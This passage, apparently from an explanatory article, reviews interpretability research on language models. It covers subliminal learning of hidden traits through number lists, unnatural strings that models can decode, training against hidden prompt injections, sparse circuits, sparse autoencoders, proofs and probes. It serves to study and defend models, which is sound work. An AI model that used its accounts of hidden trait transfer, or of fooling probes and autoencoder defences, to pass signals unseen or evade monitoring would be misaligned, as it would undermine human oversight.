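Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The argument about non-robust features doesn't carry over directly to language models, because it relies on changes too small for people to notice.

### What changes with text

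An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see. The smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes one token, which a careful reader can see. Text also has no obvious equivalent of ε. The number of changed words would be a poor measure, because adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Researchers often choose one kind of change instead, such as swapping words for synonyms. But *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a model trained to withstand synonym swaps may still fail on paraphrases.

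A language model also has no single standard accuracy. It answers questions, translates and writes programs, so a pattern that improves accuracy on one task may reduce it on another.

These differences weaken the inference that if a pattern is brittle, people can't understand it. People can see every change to a text, so a pattern's brittleness is little evidence of whether they can understand it.

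Researchers can still test other steps in a modified form. They can check whether training against a particular attack lowers performance on ordinary tasks, whether models learn from text in which people find no information, and whether parts of a model's processing correspond to ordinary words.

### A preference hidden in numbers

The closest counterpart to the relabelled images is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a student model on the remaining lists. The student is usually a copy of the same model without the instruction. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait. When asked for a favourite animal, the first student names owls more often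 than the control does.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher. It used freely available models because OpenAI no longer offers the training service behind the main original results. The effect appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model and was stronger for politicians than for animals. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for its control.

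Chess moves also transmitted the preferences, though less well than numbers did. But after training on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs and tigers, the Qwen students named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise reports meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models.

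The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's parameters. The addition's rank limits how complicated it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

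The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, also had to be the same in training and testing. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in Pythia-160M, a small research model, when they trained all of its parameters (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). So LoRA is not always necessary, although the effect may depend on it in some models.

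### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to start from the same model. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that both start with parameters θ₀, and that training has changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let *J*(*x*) be the matrix that describes how the model's output on a text *x* responds to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*(*x*)Δ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by η*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ, where η depends on the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

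$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

This holds for any text *x*, so imitating the teacher's numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's parameters, and usually moves it closer, even if the teacher's training was about owls. A student that starts with different parameters has a different *J*, so the overlap can be positive or negative.

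The calculation does not directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains transfer through steering vectors, which are directions that produce a trait when added to a model's activations. For ten traits, these vectors helped predict text from the model they came from more reliably than text from other models.

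Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did. For those students only, it also gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal. Pythia and OLMo are two families of research models.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them |
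|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. The medians overstate the typical effect between different models, because most students did not beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

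*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers. A student based on Meta's Llama named cats in only a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. But those probabilities include the one for the word "bear", so they partly reveal the preference. In a version of this training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed animal names.

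The relabelled images worked across network designs because the patterns added to them also occur in ordinary photographs. But numbers have no inherent link to a love of cats, so an unrelated model is unlikely to learn one from ordinary text. The link seems to exist mainly inside one model and its copies.

Subliminal learning therefore shows that language models can learn from patterns that people do not see. The argument about non-robust features also depends on such patterns making models more accurate, which subliminal learning does not show.

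An experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026) comes closer, because it transferred a skill with right and wrong answers. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer ordinary instructions, and trained a student on the answers. The student improved at counting letters, while a control student stayed at 26.6%, the same as the original model. But the teacher and student again started from the same model, so the student may have moved towards the teacher's parameters without learning a pattern that would help other models.

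### Putting the hidden signal into words

A person reading the number lists will not detect a love of pandas in them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists from the control's. Given one list of each kind, it would correctly identify the teacher's 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that the two kinds are not meaningfully separable.

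However, a student sees 10,000 lists. If the 3-point edge is real and the classifier's scores follow bell curves, averaging the scores over 1,000 lists would identify the teacher about 95% of the time. The signal could then resemble the weak features described by Tsipras and colleagues, which predict a great deal when combined even though each one predicts almost nothing.

In some models, part of the signal can be described simply. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher began its lists with each number. They then replaced every number in a new set of lists with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. Training on these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling numbers between lists removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models apparently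 depends more on where each number appears.

A table of frequencies describes the pattern but doesn't explain why it leads to pandas, and there may be no explanation in terms of meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the parameters of the teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The paper takes this as evidence that the signal comes from structure in the model that has no conceptual meaning.

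A person can still get a useful explanation in plain language. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called SALVE, which approximately recovered the teacher's original instruction from the numbers. It worked even for data that hardly changed the Llama students trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) instead identified the trait of nearly every trained student from its parameters.

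This partly supports Filan's suggestion that something can look random and still have an intuitive explanation. "The teacher loved cats" is easy to understand and helps to predict both the numbers and the student's answers. But people need a computer to find it, and it doesn't explain why the teacher wrote one number rather than another.

### Nonsense that models can use

Other researchers have searched for text that looks meaningless to people but still conveys a particular message to a model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started from an ordinary passage *S*, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. They then replaced one token at a time, looking for the string *S*′ from which a set of models *M* could best reconstruct the passage:

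$$S'=\arg\max_{x}\ \sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S\mid x,t)$$

Here *t* is the instruction asking for a reconstruction, such as a request to translate the string into natural language. The search used two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. One passage was about a girl who collected starfish with different numbers of arms. The search result for this passage mixed words from it with fragments of computer code and unrelated words such as "algebra" and "dinner".

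Duan and colleagues then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked ordinary questions about the passages. Some passages contained invented facts, so the models could not answer from memory. Others were simple arithmetic problems. The table shows the five models' average accuracy.

| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
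| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Result of the search | 80% | 54% |

The strings therefore work on models that were not used in the search, as many adversarial images do. The search also doubled accuracy on the arithmetic problems, so the strings convey more than a list of shuffled words.

But they are less alien than they look, because the models gave most weight to tokens from the original passage. When Duan and colleagues excluded those tokens from the search, performance dropped substantially. In the fixed-target images, by contrast, everything visible suggested the wrong class. A patient reader might also answer some of the questions, and a test with volunteers would show how many.

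Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers in which they had turned the instructions into nonsense but left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o rated these models about as highly as models trained on the ordinary instructions. Much of what they learned may have come from the answers. On a set of standard tests, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training with either nonsense or ordinary instructions, and 58.2% after training with blank ones. The nonsense made a bigger difference for the much larger Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with nonsense instructions and 63.1% with blank ones.

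These results show that models can extract meaning from text that people would dismiss as noise, but not that models rely on such patterns in ordinary text, where strings like these hardly ever occur. The ability could be a side effect of learning to process typing errors and badly formatted web pages.

### The part that corresponds to words

Other evidence suggests that people can understand part of a language model's processing through ordinary words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations *h* affects the final layer at the same and later positions *t*′, averaged over a thousand texts:

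$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The model turns its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Combining that step with *J*ℓ gives each token a direction in layer ℓ that represents a tendency to output that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as whatever a few of these directions can represent together. About 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the middle layers, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance.

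This small share has a large effect on some tasks. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model must identify the animal as a spider. The direction for "spider" was active even though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

In 90 questions of this kind, they split the representation of the unstated step into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. When they swapped the inside part for that of another concept, the answer changed to match the new concept 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part had this effect 28% of the time, but only 6% of the time when they kept the relevant J-space activity fixed.

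Much of the processing outside the J-space is routine. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model answered that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space directions at each position reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero in the strongest version of the test, but it hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

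So more than 90% of the variance lies outside the part that this method links to words, but this does not mean that people cannot understand 90% of the processing. Variance is a poor measure of importance, as in the earlier two-feature task, where one feature was small but heavily weighted. The method also covers only concepts that a single token can name.

Some of what lies outside the J-space is also easy to describe. For example, the model tracks the length of a line of text to decide where to break it, and the count enters the J-space only when a question requires it. The J-space also does not separate robust features from non-robust ones, since a direction linked to a familiar word could still be easy for an attacker to activate.

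A recognisable word is also only part of an explanation, because it identifies an intermediate result without showing how the model reached it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues cite earlier work from the same group on how language models add numbers, in which a model's own account of its method had little to do with how it had reached the result. The commentary also includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an openly available model.

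### What robust training costs

Robust training often makes language models worse at ordinary tasks. *PIPETTE* (2026) trained models to ignore instructions that an attacker hides in material the models read, then tested them on 97 tasks without any attack. The table shows how many tasks they completed, with results for two sets of training attacks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
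| None | 60 | 39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53 and 59 | 29 and 25 |
| Imitation of example answers | 48 and 52 | 15 and 16 |

The number of tasks lost ranged from one to more than half of those the original model could do. The training method matters, as it does for images. *MixAT* (2025) reports that one existing method made models steadily less useful as it made them more robust, and that another offered a better balance. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) added a rule that gives more weight to the attacks a model handles worst. In one comparison, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.125% to 1.25%, while the average score on ordinary tasks rose from 80.71% to 83.21%. Both models in that comparison had already had adversarial training, so the gain does not show that they became robust without getting worse at ordinary tasks.

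None of these results shows that better training could not prevent the loss in performance. The researchers adjusted finished models, which may have lost some skills simply because the new training did not exercise them. A model that learns to ignore hidden instructions may also start to ignore legitimate ones. The losses also do not show whether the models gave up patterns that people cannot understand, because the attacks consist of text that anyone can read.

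Researchers could test whether robust training makes a language model's internals easier to understand by applying the method of Gurnee and colleagues to the same model before and after adversarial training. Performance scores cannot show this. If robust training helps, swapping one recognisable concept for another should change more of the model's answers in the expected way after adversarial training. Researchers would also need a control model given the same amount of ordinary training, since any further training could change the result.

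## What kinds of explanation remain possible?

If nobody can explain an accurate network both faithfully and intuitively, researchers could train a different network that is easier to understand. They could also explain part of the original network and measure how much they have missed, or accept explanations that a computer can check but people cannot grasp intuitively. Each choice has a drawback, and researchers disagree about which drawback is acceptable.

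### Training a network to be readable

Besides training a network to be robust, researchers can make it easier to understand by limiting its connections. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, each neuron has so many connections that the network can spread one concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discouraged this by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero.

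Their training starts with a dense network, in which every weight can be nonzero. After each step, the training program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remains.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained these networks on Python code. They devised 20 small tasks in which a network chooses between two ways to continue a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the part of the network with the fewest connections that could still perform well when they held everything else at its average activation. They call this part a circuit. The sparse networks' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of dense networks that predicted code equally well.

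The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. Removing the circuits severely damaged the networks' performance on the tasks, so the networks depend on them.

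A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose a flat list has one open bracket among 20 tokens, an average of 0.05, and a nested list has two, an average of 0.10. A threshold of 0.075 separates them. But a nested list with two open brackets among 40 tokens also averages 0.05, so the circuit would classify it as flat.

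Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to predict this weakness, then confirmed that long lists fooled the whole network. The long lists also fooled dense networks of similar ability. The researchers fooled their own network a second way, with an unmatched bracket in a comment. These attacks are not small changes in the sense used for photographs, but they show that a computation people fully understand can still be easy to fool.

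The main drawback of sparse networks is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both predictions and readability, because the network has more ways to arrange its connections and each neuron has fewer of them. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable models.

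Casper had expected more readable networks to be less accurate, but a sparse network can predict code as well as a small dense one if it is given more computation. However, Python code may contain few useful patterns that people cannot see, so this result does not show whether the same would be true for photographs.

The evidence also comes from very simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. A stricter test requires any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable, and the circuits passed it for only some tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of the weights in a dense network.

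Gao and colleagues also tried to explain a dense network by training a sparse one alongside it, with translators between the two networks' activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated this change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

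Researchers can also use circuit size to test whether robust training makes a language model easier to understand. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares two versions of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that were trained further with and without attacks on the model's internal representation of words. Both versions chose the right one of two names to complete a sentence more than 99% of the time. Recovering 95% of this behaviour took about 16,000 of the standard model's 32,491 connections, but only 2,000 of the robust model's. However, a rougher explanation that recovered 70% took fewer connections in the standard model (512) than in the robust one (1,000).

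Robust training made a faithful explanation much shorter, but it also lowered the model's score on a second task, predicting a year later than one already mentioned, from 0.671 to 0.442. Also, 2,000 connections are still far more than anyone can grasp at once.

### When readable models cost nothing

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy must conflict with interpretability. Her argument mainly concerns structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. She writes that simple models often perform about as well as neural networks on such data.

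Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, found a model that uses only three. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

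Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS is secret but not especially complicated, so comparing it with simple rules does not show that such rules can match a neural network. She also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, and these are better evidence for her claim.

She gives a general reason to expect readable models to exist. When data are limited, many different models are often almost equally accurate, and a large and varied collection of such models probably includes a readable one. But having many accurate models does not guarantee a readable one. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that ignores the 10,000 weak features cannot be more than 95% accurate. Countless classifiers reach 99%, since tiny changes to their weights hardly affect accuracy, but all of them use the weak features.

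Photographs are harder because a single pixel value means very little. For these, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of a sparrow in the training pictures. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

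The comparisons are part of the network's actual computation, which makes them more faithful than an explanation added afterwards. But the network also learns how to measure similarity. Engstrom and colleagues found that in a standard network, pictures with nothing visible in common can have nearly the same internal representation. The network could therefore match two throats because of a faint pattern, while a person looking at the pair would assume it had matched their colour.

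### Explaining part of a network

Someone explaining an existing network can describe part of it and measure the rest. Rudin objects that if an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, people cannot tell whether a given case is among the other 10%. An explanation can also predict a model's answers well but misdescribe how the model reaches them. This could happen if the explanation is based on race but the model uses age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race.

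Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries, avoid part of this problem because researchers can put the rewritten activations back into the network. If the network then performs as well as before, the entries contain the information it needs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports this test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries. With the rewritten activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

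Other studies report the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers compared with deleting the activations, which makes the results look better. Deleting the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers delete the activations, and is 2.5 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 95% of the loss, but an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 could still mean a much weaker model.

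The share of variance a dictionary explains can be just as misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the model's activations. But about 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, which is easy to reconstruct. The dictionaries left 33.0% of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models in the study, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33% when 64 entries could be active at once.

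Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what dictionaries leave out in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If *x* is a list of activations and *x̂* its reconstruction, they split the error into two parts:

$$x-\hat x \;=\; Bx \;+\; e_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

*B* is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activations *x*. The predictable part, *Bx*, made up about half of the error, but the share varied from 15% to 72%. A large predictable part suggests that the dictionary mostly misses certain directions.

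The other part, which is nonlinear, is more of an obstacle to a full explanation. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, so a larger dictionary may never remove it. When Engels and colleagues trained new sparse autoencoders on each part separately, the one trained on the nonlinear part was less accurate at reconstructing it, and its entries were harder to interpret. Leaving this part out also made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to its size, so it contains something the model uses.

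### Could the remainder hold non-robust features?

A sparse autoencoder could easily miss non-robust features, because its training rewards it for reconstructing large activations and a non-robust feature can be small. In the earlier task with one large, noisy feature and one small, precise feature, their variances across both classes are 1 + 1² = 2 and 0.01 + 0.2² = 0.05, respectively. A reconstruction that keeps only the large feature explains 97.6% of the variance, but using it as input to the standard classifier lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%.

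Dictionaries do miss features in this way in tests where the right answer is known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from known features. When some features were much more active than others, as in real models, all four explained 71% of the variance but found only the most active features, which made up 43% of the total for the best autoencoder and 7% to 9% for the others.

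Gorton and Lewis found that reconstruction was better for robust image classifiers. This would make sense if the part left unreconstructed held fragile features that robust training removes, although they attribute the improvement to less superposition. In Elimadi's language models, robust training reduced the reconstruction error by only 2.65%.

Attacks on language models offer one way to look for fragile patterns in the remainder. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a defence against strings that attackers add to a prompt. Researchers insert sparse autoencoders into a model's intermediate layers, so that the later layers receive only the reconstruction. If an attack designed for the original model then failed, part of what made it work might lie in the remainder. But a reconstruction can also distort the signal in other ways, and an attacker who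 knows about the autoencoder can design the string with it in place.

Such a test also would not show whether the remainder helps a network classify ordinary images. Researchers could check this by training a simple classifier on only the remainder of a standard image network's activations. If the classifier recognised new photographs well but misclassified them after small attacks, the remainder would contain useful non-robust features. They could then train a second classifier on the reconstruction and compare how much each part contributes to standard and robust accuracy.

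A small remainder would not guarantee a good explanation either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six dictionaries for one layer of a small Gemma model. Their reconstruction accuracy had almost no correlation with how well the effects of single entries predicted their combined effect. Someone who understood each entry could therefore still be wrong about the model's behaviour.

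### Explanations that need no intuition

Even if some features are not intuitive to people, an explanation can still state precisely how they produce the network's behaviour, and a computer can judge how good the explanation is. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center propose doing this with heuristic arguments. These rest on the common practice of assuming that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason not to. They want a procedure that takes a set of such arguments and returns a best estimate. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, this estimate can change when someone adds another argument.

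The task with 10,000 weak features gives a simple example. If every pair of features has a correlation of *r* within a class, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(d-1)\,r}{d}},\qquad d=10{,}000$$

If we presume independence, *r* is zero, and the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time, as before. Suppose someone then shows that *r* is 0.01. The standard deviation rises from 0.01 to about 0.10 while the centre stays at 0.03, so the estimated accuracy falls to 62%. We can follow both arguments without recognising any of the weak features, and the second corrects the first without running the classifier.

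This remains a goal for real networks. The main open problem Christiano and colleagues pose is to find a procedure that accepts sound arguments of this kind but not spurious ones. If a procedure accepted spurious arguments, someone could shift its estimate by pointing out true but unrepresentative correlations.

Compact proofs set a stricter standard for explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the method turns an explanation into a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's parameters and returns a lower bound on its accuracy over a given distribution of inputs. A good explanation lets the verifier guarantee a bound close to the true accuracy with little computation.

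*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested the method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. If a network reads four numbers between 0 and 63, running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, would prove its exact accuracy without explaining how it works. One possible explanation is that the network gives larger numbers more attention and copies the number that gets the most.

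A simplified verifier could test this explanation with 127 checks. The first 63 test whether each number gets at least ten times as much attention as the next smaller one. If so, the largest number in an input gets at least 10/13 of the attention, even if the other three are only one smaller. The other 64 test, for each number, whether the network outputs it whenever it gets at least that share. If every check succeeds, the network is right on all 16.8 million inputs.

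If only the check on 62 and 63 fails, the verifier has to give up on every input that contains a 63. That leaves 63⁴ inputs, so it can still guarantee an accuracy of 93.9%. The network's actual accuracy may be higher, because it may handle many of the abandoned inputs correctly. A vaguer explanation, such as "the network compares the numbers", would not shorten the proof, so it would score badly even if people found it satisfying.

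Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that the guaranteed accuracy can indicate how faithful an explanation is. But their transformers had only one layer, and the proofs did not lead to any important new insight. The chief obstacle was small errors with no pattern that an explanation could capture. A proof has to assume that these errors add up in the worst way. If there are 10,000 independent errors of size 0.001, their sum would typically be about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a sum of 10.

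Gross and colleagues suggest that heuristic arguments could help by estimating the typical case. This would work for standard accuracy, but an attacker chooses changes that make small effects add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum. An estimate that assumes these effects are independent could therefore be accurate for ordinary photographs but badly wrong for attacked ones.

People can have good reason to believe a proof without following every step, which helps answer the objection that all such methods require people to trust a check they cannot follow. The program that checks a proof can be short enough to read, and different groups can write their own. People can also understand the result, for example that a network is right on at least 93.9% of inputs. This answer is weaker for heuristic arguments, because nobody yet has a procedure that reliably rejects spurious ones.

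Even a perfect check may not test what people care about. Rudin describes a medical network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. Someone could correctly prove that such a network was accurate on images from the same hospitals, but a doctor would still want to know about the word, because the network might fail with a new machine.

### What researchers want from interpretability

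Some researchers still aim to understand networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, points to simpler and more faithful circuits as evidence of progress. It argues that knowing a network's mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is happening inside it.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from this goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes choosing problems that matter for the safety of current models and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

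Nanda said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. He wants a portfolio of such tools, each adding some confidence that a system is safe. A probe can be useful even if nobody understands the features it relies on. But researchers usually train probes for accuracy, so a probe may itself rely on patterns that an attacker can reverse.

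A critique of this approach, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that it selects for the wrong research. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results have to compete with methods that ignore the internals. So the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they improve understanding.

In practice, the two aims overlap. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look in them for circuits that also occur in larger models. They also propose training a sparse network to explain how a leading model handles one important kind of task, such as tasks involving deception. This might tell people what they most need to know, though it would leave most of the model unexplained.
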